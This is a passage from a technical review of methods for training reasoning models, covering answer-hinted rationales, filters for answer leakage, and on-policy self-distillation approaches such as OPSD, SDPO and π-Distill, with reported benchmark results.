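These criteria mostly describe what an independent analysis looks like. An analysis that cites real values but draws the wrong inference from them can still score 3. Only the top score requires a well-supported conclusion, and no score requires the conclusion to match the correct label. The final-answer check doesn't catch a mismatch either, because the model leaves out the label and the software adds the correct one afterwards. An analysis that points towards "benign" could therefore enter the training set with the label "malicious".

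Khanna and colleagues do not report how many analyses the judge rejected, and they did not train a model without the judge, so its effect is unknown, as is the effect of rationalisation itself. The judge checks only the hinted analyses, although the classifier's correct forward attempts also include many lucky guesses because there are only two possible labels.

The paper does report a test in which a judge assessed prompts instead of rationales. An automatic search for the most accurate prompt found one that scored 87.5% on validation data, but it consisted largely of rigid numerical rules. When a judge also scored each prompt on qualities such as how well it encouraged reasoning, the search found one that scored 72.0%. Khanna and colleagues chose the less accurate prompt because rigid rules fail on exceptions and give analysts unhelpful explanations. Using a judge can therefore improve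 how the reasoning reads while lowering accuracy, at least at first.

Judge models also disagree about how much a rationale depends on the answer. Peng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the same 500 rationales per method. Each judge was first given only the question and rationale, and scored whether the reasoning could stand on its own. It was then given the answer too, and scored how much the answer seemed to have shaped the reasoning.

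For ordinary hinted rationales, Claude gave an average dependence score of 3.56 and GPT-5.4 gave 4.48. When the generator was prompted to hide the answer, Claude's average rose slightly to 3.59 and GPT-5.4's fell to 4.38. Both judges rated the same method best overall, so they can help compare methods. But filtering individual rationales with a fixed cut-off would keep quite different data depending on the judge.

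### Filters based on probabilities

A model's own probabilities can reveal a logical jump in a rationale that reads smoothly. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used these probabilities to filter rationales for competition mathematics. Its generator, Qwen3-32B, first attempted each of 919 AIME problems 30 times without the answer, and was then given the answer to those it solved in fewer than half of its attempts.

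The method also repaired failed attempts at problems with at most one success. Software found the largest rise in entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, within the first third of an attempt and cut the attempt just before it. The model then continued from there with the answer in view.

The filter divides each rationale into steps and calculates a suspicion ratio for step $s_t$:

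$$R_t=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})}{-\log p(y\mid x,s_{\leq t})+0.01}.$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is 1 for completely predictable text and rises as the text becomes more surprising. The denominator measures how uncertain the model still is about the correct answer $y$ after reading the step. The ratio is therefore high when a surprising step makes the answer obvious. The filter ignores the last two steps, where a conclusion is expected, and scores the rationale by the highest ratio among the remaining steps. It then discards the 20% of rationales with the highest scores.

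Suppose an ordinary step has a perplexity of 3 and leaves the answer with a negative log-probability of 2. Its ratio is about 1.5. A step that states the answer outright might have a perplexity of 20 and reduce the answer's negative log-probability to 0.05, for a ratio of about 333.

But the denominator is also tiny when a model has derived the answer without seeing it and goes on to check it. With a perplexity of 1.5 and a negative log-probability of 0.01, a routine checking step has a ratio of 75. The filter may therefore penalise careful checking. It can also miss an argument that moves towards the answer in small, unsurprising steps.

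Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine 30 rationales from each source and count those with invalid reasoning or a shortcut from the known answer.

| Source | Problematic before filtering | Problematic after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Forward attempts | 1 of 30 | Not filtered |
| Answer shown from the start | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Repaired attempts | 8 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Rationales that the filter rejected | 17 of 30 | – |

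The problematic share of the two hinted sources combined fell from 13 in 60 to 5 in 60, or by about two standard errors. The other 13 of the 30 rejected rationales were acceptable. Judging by these counts, the filter removes roughly three-fifths of the problematic rationales and a tenth of the acceptable ones, though the samples are too small for more than a rough estimate.

Training without the filter lowered the accuracy of the student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from 54.0% to 42.1% on AIME 2024 and from 90.6% to 88.5% on MATH-500. The AIME loss is large, but that test has only 30 problems, and leaving out either of two other parts of the method lowered the score almost as much. Zhang and colleagues did not train a student after discarding a random 20% of the hinted rationales, which would have separated the effect of the filter's choices from the effect of training on fewer hinted rationales.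 They describe the filter as a heuristic that cannot verify individual steps.

Peng and colleagues abandoned their own measure based on how entropy rose and fell over a rationale, on the theory that reasoning towards a known answer produces an unnatural pattern. The score depended heavily on length, with a rank correlation of 0.72 among rationales written by the same methods. A short, smooth rationale could score well while giving away the whole answer.

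Their replacement compares the entropy of the next token with and without the answer in the prompt:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(r_t\mid x,r_{<t})-H(r_t\mid x,y,r_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the rationale and $H$ is the entropy. A large value means the answer makes the text much easier to predict. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured it at five points in each rationale. The average, multiplied by 100, was 2.3 for forward rationales and 31.5 for ordinary hinted ones.

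That separation is far wider than the one from answer position, but it probably overstates how well the measure works. The "answer" in these tests was a whole chatbot response, which reveals much more about the reasoning than a single number would. The forward rationales also led to their own responses, so the reference response was less useful for predicting them. The measure detects dependence on the answer, which a logically sound rationale can also have.

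### Solving the problem again from the rationale

A more demanding test is to delete the answer from a rationale and see whether another model can recover it. If the rationale contains a real argument, the other model should do better with it than without it. A rationale that restates the question or gives no reason should barely help. A rationale that attaches the answer to an unrelated calculation should fail, because the calculation leads to a different answer. The weights used in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou et al.) include a graded version of this test.

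Cheng and colleagues gave reader models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters increasing portions of a stronger model's forward reasoning, adding a tenth at a time. When the readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers on AIME problems that the stronger model had solved came only once the text had stated the answer. If a trainer leaves the answer in the text, this test mostly measures whether the reader can copy it.

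On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64.4% of the first correct answers came before the text gave the answer away. The readers could already solve 41% to 63% of these questions without help, so many of these early answers probably came from their own knowledge. A trainer therefore needs a baseline in which the reader answers without the rationale.

The AIME result also suggests that cutting everything from the first mention of the answer onwards would make many good rationales fail. The reasoning was a genuine forward attempt, yet the text before the answer was rarely enough for an immediate solution. In a second setting, where readers could continue the reasoning themselves, 88% of their first correct answers on AIME came before the text stated the answer. Letting readers continue would fail fewer good rationales, but they may be supplying the missing steps. Deleting only the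 answer itself preserves more of the argument, though a nearby equation may still give it away.

Re-solving also does not distinguish a true argument from a false one with the same conclusion. In Sharma and colleagues' example, the claim that a polar bear has camouflage for the desert would lead a trusting reader to the marked picture. Re-solving is especially weak for yes/no questions, since any one-sided argument shows which answer to choose.

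Peng and colleagues use a similar measurement for the opposite purpose. They calculate how much a rationale raises the probability of the known answer, and treat an unusually large increase as a sign that the rationale encodes the answer. But a good argument should also raise this probability. Because they do not remove the answer from rationales that state it, their measure cannot distinguish a convincing derivation from a copied answer.

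### Sound text that makes poor training data

Suppose a problem asks for the larger prime factor of 8,051, and the prompt gives the answer, 97. The model writes that 8,051 is $90^2-7^2$, which equals $(90-7)(90+7)$, or $83\times97$, and that both factors are prime. Every step is true, the answer comes last, and a reader could easily finish the argument without being told the answer. Nothing in the text would justify rejecting this rationale.

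The model may nevertheless have found the route by dividing 8,051 by 97 and working backwards to a neat identity. A model without the answer could write the same text after trying the nearest square number, so the difference appears only over many problems. Forward attempts at other numbers would include squares that yield no factors and divisions that leave a remainder, whereas a model that knows the factors can always choose a route that works. A student trained on routes that always work sees few examples of choosing between methods or recovering from a bad choice.

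This would explain why deleting the line that first stated the answer did not fully repair the damage in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

Peng and colleagues found that a rationale can show fewer signs of the answer while being more strongly influenced by it. When they told the generator not to reveal the answer, the rationales shared slightly fewer distinctive words with the answer, but the entropy gap rose from 31.5 to 34.7. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. The increase was much smaller when they repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, so the effect may not be general.

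The student models gained little from the cleaner text. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 barely changed, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 56.7% to 52.5%. On a multi-turn instruction-following test, hiding the answer lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 38.2 to 35.5.

Changing how the model wrote the rationales worked better. Peng and colleagues had it write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without any results, and then expand the outline into a full rationale. The entropy gap fell to 22.8, and Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% on AIME. That is only two more problems out of 30 than with ordinary hinted rationales, and still far below the untrained model's score. On ArenaHard, the test of open-ended requests, the outline raised the score from 50.8 to 56.3.

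*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that observation alone cannot distinguish a rationale that led to an answer from one written afterwards to fit it. The two can contain the same words, so a test has to change something and measure the effect. For training data, that means training students and comparing them, as Lee and colleagues did, which takes far more resources than any check on the text.

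## Showing the answer to a teacher copy of the model instead

Every check on hinted rationales has to deal with text that a model wrote when it could see the answer. On-policy self-distillation avoids producing such text. One copy of the model, the student, attempts each problem without the answer. A second copy, the teacher, has the answer or a worked solution in its prompt. It reads the student's attempt and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

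Three groups published versions of this method in January 2026. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced OPSD, which gives the teacher reference solutions to mathematics problems. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO, whose teacher sees feedback such as a program's error message, or an earlier correct attempt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) puts a demonstration of the task in the teacher's prompt and aims to add new skills without losing old ones.

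### The loss, worked at one token

One training example in OPSD goes through four steps:

1. The student samples an attempt $r$ at problem $x$ and stops after at most 1,024 tokens.
2. Software builds the teacher's prompt from the problem, the reference solution $z$ and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It then appends the student's attempt.
3. At every position in the attempt, the student and the teacher each assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The teacher writes nothing.
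4. A training step changes the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher keeps the parameters of the original model.

With $p$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, the loss for one problem is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{n=1}^{|r|}\sum_{v}q(v\mid x,z,r_{<n})\,\log\frac{q(v\mid x,z,r_{<n})}{p(v\mid x,r_{<n})}\right].$$

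The inner sum runs over all tokens $v$ and is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

Suppose the student is working on the problem about Josh's house and has written "The repairs add 150% of". The correct continuation is the purchase price, \$80,000. The probabilities below are invented, and each amount counts as one token.

| Next token | Student, $p$ | Teacher, $q$ | Contribution to the loss | Push on the student's raw score, $q-p$ |
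|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$80,000 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.60 |
| \$50,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.45 |
| \$130,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.15 |

The loss at this position is 0.80 nats. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) derives the push on each raw score, which is proportional to $q-p$. If a training step changed each score by exactly $q-p$, the probability of "\$80,000" would rise from 0.30 to 0.53.

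If the student mistakenly sampled "\$50,000" in its attempt, the teacher predicts the next token after that mistake, so the student also learns how a copy that has seen the answer would continue from there. A rationale written from the answer seldom includes such mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues modified this loss because the teacher and student disagreed most on style words, such as "so" and "maybe". With Qwen3-1.7B, the average divergence was 0.85 nats at style words and 0.14 at mathematical ones. They capped each token's contribution to the loss, which prevented accuracy from collapsing during training. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) gives the cap as 0.05. But a contribution above the cap is constant, so it doesn't change the student, and the method learns mainly from mild disagreements. In the example, the capped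 loss would not raise the student's probability of "\$80,000".

### What changes from STaR

| | STaR's rationalisation | OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the training text | The model with the answer in its prompt | The model without the answer |
| Where the answer enters | The prompt for writing the rationale | The prompt of the copy that scores the attempt |
| What the student imitates | The tokens of one finished rationale | The teacher's probabilities for every possible next token |
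| Texts used for training | Those that end in the correct answer | All attempts, right or wrong |
| Problems that use the answer | Those the model failed | All problems |

Zhao and colleagues say that STaR, unlike their method OPSD, learns nothing when every attempt fails. That is true only of STaR's forward attempts, since rationalisation is meant to let it learn from such problems. On a failed problem, STaR discards the attempt and trains on a rationale written from the correct answer, whereas OPSD keeps the attempt and trains the student to continue it differently.

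Showing the answer to a teacher copy instead removes one form of leakage. The hinted model writes no text, so the student never trains on a line that states the supplied answer, or on steps a model produced because it had been shown that answer. For the same reason, the training set cannot fill up with the bare assertions that a hinted model tends to write instead of derivations.

The teacher's confidence still depends on the solution. A solver without it might give two methods similar probabilities, while the teacher favours the one that the solution uses. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that the student, which cannot see $z$, can at best match the average of the teacher's predictions over all the solutions that might accompany the problem. Suppose two solutions are equally likely, and the teacher gives the token "factor" a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.1 with the other.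 The best student gives it 0.5, which leaves an average loss of 0.37 nats. This loss is the mutual information between the next token and the solution, and a larger student cannot remove it.

In a real dataset, each problem usually comes with a single solution, so the student can reduce the loss further by memorising which solution belongs to which problem. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), the useful part of the teacher's signal dominates early in training and accuracy rises quickly, but the part specific to each solution dominates later. Zhao and colleagues note that performance can collapse when training continues for more than 100 steps. This fits the *DemoPSD* account, but the collapse could have other causes.

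Averaging over solutions would only partly fix the teacher's signal. It would restore uncertainty about which method comes next, but not expressions of doubt, because a teacher shown either solution is unlikely to write "wait".

Some later methods limit the teacher's influence. *Self-Distilled RLVR* makes an attempt more or less probable based on the final-answer check, and uses the teacher only to adjust the size of the change at each token. *iSDFT* (2026) sets a target that contains only a prescribed amount of the teacher's extra information. *CEPO* (2026), which builds on *Self-Distilled RLVR*, reports that both OPSD and SDPO scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

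### Early results and a hidden difference between the copies

Zhao and colleagues had reported gains with three Qwen3 models, which they trained on up to 30,000 mathematics problems and tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another competition for secondary-school students. The table gives the average over the three tests. "Best" means the best checkpoint, chosen separately for each test.

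| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD after 100 steps | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

After a fixed 100 steps, the smallest model gained 5.4 points over its untrained version, the middle one 0.2 and the largest 1.6. The paper says that OPSD matched or beat GRPO in every setting, but the 8B model's best score on HMMT was 45.8% with OPSD and 46.7% with GRPO. OPSD needed far less text, with one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem compared with GRPO's eight of up to 16,000. However, Robert and Qader cite a comparison at an equalised budget in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step 11.2.

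The two copies also ran in different modes. The student wrote its attempts with Qwen3's thinking mode off, while the teacher scored them with it on. Zhao and colleagues then tested the student with thinking on. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a thinking model correcting a non-thinking one, rather than from the teacher seeing the solution.

### How much the teacher needs to see

Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the reference altogether. They prepared six versions of the reference, with the same final answer, for each of 5,319 mathematics problems and trained Qwen3-1.7B using Zhao and colleagues' combination of modes. The table shows the gains in points over the untrained model, measured on held-out problems of the same kind after 100 training steps and on the three competitions after 50.

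| In the teacher's prompt | Average length in tokens | Gain on similar problems | Gain on competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| The answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Final answer only | 13 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Ordered key steps | 284 | 2.8 | – |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
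| Full reasoning | 4,916 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Most of the gain came without showing the teacher any reference, and showing it a wrong answer worked almost as well as showing it none. The polished solution added 1.3 points on similar problems (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4), but this is not significant after correcting for six comparisons. The competitions had only 90 problems, so the differences there are too small to rank the references.

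The reference had a clearer effect in a second model family. After 50 steps, SmolLM3-3B scored 2.0 points higher when trained with full reasoning than with no reference. By step 100, however, the models trained with full reasoning, with the answer only and with no reference all scored below the untrained model.

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a full solution with shorter hints at three model sizes. Three of the hints leave out the answer. One names a strategy, another describes how to look at the problem without choosing a method, and the third gives only the problem's category. The scores are again averages over the same three competitions, using the best of eight checkpoints for each.

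| In the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Way of looking at the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

Taking the best checkpoint exaggerates every gain over the untrained model, which was evaluated only once. But this affects all the trained models alike, and their scores are close. The category hint averages 18 tokens and can hardly explain how to solve a problem, yet it did about as well as a worked solution of 657 tokens. Tian and colleagues did not test a version without a hint, but Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that it would also have improved.

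Together, these experiments contradict both the claim that the bare answer is the riskiest thing to show the teacher and the claim that it leaves the student near its starting point. Students whose teacher saw only the answer improved at every size. At 4B and 8B they finished within 0.2 points of those whose teacher saw the full solution, and at 1.7B they were 1.8 points behind. But in Zhang and colleagues' test the answer itself contributed little, since the student gained nearly as much when the teacher had no reference.

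Showing the teacher too much seems to be the larger risk. Full reasoning produced the smallest gain on competition problems in Zhang and colleagues' test, and the full solution changed the teacher's initial predictions most in Tian and colleagues'. But when Zhang and colleagues had the student write long attempts with thinking on, its accuracy fell below the untrained model's whether the teacher saw only the answer, the polished solution or the full reasoning. This set-up changed the student's mode, the length of its attempts and the share of each attempt that the loss covered, so it is unclear which of them caused the harm.

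Several methods have moved away from showing the teacher the complete solution. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this a default that later work adopted without justification, and varies how much of the reasoning the teacher sees. In *B-OPSD*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the model write a brief from the question alone, listing relevant principles and likely pitfalls. Putting this brief in the teacher's prompt gave higher average accuracy than OPSD at all three Qwen3 sizes.

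Another option is to show the teacher one of the student's own correct attempts. Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, sample several attempts per problem, show the teacher the shortest correct one and have it score the longest wrong one. Combined with GRPO, this method reached 65.6% with Qwen3-8B, 0.8 points above OPSD, but OPSD did better overall with the smaller models. The method needs at least one correct attempt, so it cannot help with problems the model always fails.

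### Losing the habit of checking

Kim and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the same 100 difficult problems with varying amounts of a solution in its prompt. Without help, the model solved these problems in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. The last column gives their count of how often ten words that signal doubt appeared.

| In the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Hesitation words per response |
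|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its thinking block | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response that the model wrote from the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The short write-up left after removing the thinking block more than doubled accuracy and kept most of the hesitation, so a partial solution can help without making the model sound certain. Instructing the model to express uncertainty while leaving the full solution in the prompt was less effective, raising the count only from 8.8 to 31.4.

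The same tendency appears when the copy that sees the answer only scores text. The average divergence between student and teacher was 0.076 nats per token, but it was up to 6.8 times as high at "Hmm" and up to 3.8 times as high at "wait". The loss therefore acts strongly where the student begins to question its work.

Kim and colleagues then trained models with SDPO, giving the teacher mathematics solutions as extra information. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 41% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the thinking block from the teacher's solution made the drop smaller, but accuracy still ended below its starting point. With thinking mode on, accuracy fell by 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B.

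One AIME problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The SDPO model worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the digits in the top row must add up to 8. It then counted ten possibilities for each column, multiplied them and answered 1,000, without applying the condition on the top row. The GRPO model returned to that condition and found the correct answer, 45.

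To test whether the lost hesitation caused the lower scores, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during ordinary GRPO training. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related experiment in which models were fine-tuned on 800 of their own rationales, written without such expressions. The AIME 2024 score fell from 50.0% to 30.0% for a DeepSeek reasoning model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The test has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to six problems and four problems.

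Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that hesitation isn't the whole explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, every kind of reference lowered the probability the teacher gave to words of reconsideration, both on the short attempts that led to gains and on the long ones that led to losses. Relaxing the training loss at those words barely changed how often the student used them. The ban on certain words and the informed teacher both lower accuracy, but perhaps partly for different reasons.

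The effect also depends on how much the model checks its work before training. A reasoning model does a lot of checking, which training can reduce. Qwen3-8B with thinking off checks much less, and SDPO changed its scores only modestly, from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024 and from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. GRPO improved the AMC score much more by teaching the model to write longer responses with more checking.

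These methods can also lower the accuracy of instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long thinking block. Kim and colleagues found that SDPO did so for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. In *VASPO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and OLMo3-7B-Instruct-DPO, and OPSD lowered the average accuracy of both. Neither model has a separate thinking mode that the teacher could use, so these students could not make the kind of gain that Zhang and colleagues found without a reference.

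Kim and colleagues repeated Zhao and colleagues' set-up with Qwen3-1.7B and saw the same contrast. Accuracy rose at first and then declined when only the teacher had thinking on, but it declined from the start when both teacher and student did. In a related SDPO experiment, letting the teacher's parameters follow the student's made the decline worse, because a more confident student led to a more confident teacher.

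Shorter, more confident reasoning can still help on familiar tasks. SDPO beat GRPO on a chemistry dataset while shortening the responses, but that dataset has only six main types of problem, and the test questions come from the same types. Kim and colleagues conclude that checking matters most when problems differ from those the model was trained on.

### π-Distill: training the informed copy as well

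Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, published in February, return to text written by the informed copy, as in STaR. Their method, π-Distill, also trains that copy to stay close to the uninformed one. Both copies share the same parameters and differ only in their prompts. With $q$ for the informed copy's distribution over whole texts, $p$ for the uninformed copy's and $R$ for the reward, the two objectives are

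$$
\begin{aligned}
J_{\text{teacher}}&=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim q}[R(r)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),\\
J_{\text{student}}&=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(r)}{q(r)}R(r)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first objective treats $p$ as fixed and trains the informed copy to succeed with text that the uninformed copy might have written. The second treats $q$ as fixed and trains the uninformed copy on that text, using the importance weight $p/q$ that STaR leaves out. The full objective is $\alpha J_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)J_{\text{student}}$. At $\alpha=0.5$ the two objectives have equal weight, and at $\alpha=1$ the uninformed copy can improve only through the shared parameters.

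The penalty changes which successful texts the teacher tends to produce. For a fixed $p$, the teacher's objective is highest when $q(r)$ is proportional to $p(r)\,e^{R(r)/\beta}$. Two texts with the same reward then have the same relative odds as under the unaided model, as they do in the posterior.

In the earlier example, the unaided model derives the answer with probability 0.02 and merely asserts it with probability 0.0001, while the hinted model asserts it 90% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal informed copy would write the derivation 99.3% of the time and the assertion 0.5%. At $\beta=1$ the penalty is too strong, and the copy would reach the correct answer only about 5% of the time, even though the answer is in its prompt.

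Penaloza and colleagues tested π-Distill on agents, models that complete tasks over many steps by calling software tools, in customer service for a shop and travel planning. The teacher also received information about the successful actions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, but not about its reasoning. This information was the complete tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a hint that the trained model wrote from the stronger model's actions.

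π-Distill consistently beat fine-tuning on the stronger model's complete reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, although it never used that reasoning. Penaloza and colleagues' own on-policy version, which adds a reward for success to the comparison with the teacher, did so only in some cases. π-Distill worked best when the information was useful and did not push the two copies far apart. In early experiments, training the informed copy first and the student afterwards did worse than training them together.

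*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious problem with on-policy self-distillation for agents. In one task, an informed agent fetched a list of music recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the most frequent one. The student trained to match it copied the two-step form without the instruction. It queried playlists instead of recommendations, declared the task complete before computing anything and submitted a variable with no value. In the worst case, the trained student performed worse than the untrained model.

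Their alternative also trains on text written with help, but keeps the help in the prompt. When most attempts at a task fail, another model writes a short instruction, the agent tries again with it, and GRPO trains on the new attempts with the instruction included. STaR deletes the hint before training, whereas keeping the instruction means the model never has to reproduce an action without the information that prompted it.

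The improvement carries over to tasks without instructions because most steps did not depend on the instructions. On training tasks that the untrained model could not solve, 78% of successful attempts had exactly one step that relied heavily on the instruction, and none had more than three. Across two agent benchmarks and three student models, the method's average score was 7% to 58% higher than that of GRPO alone.
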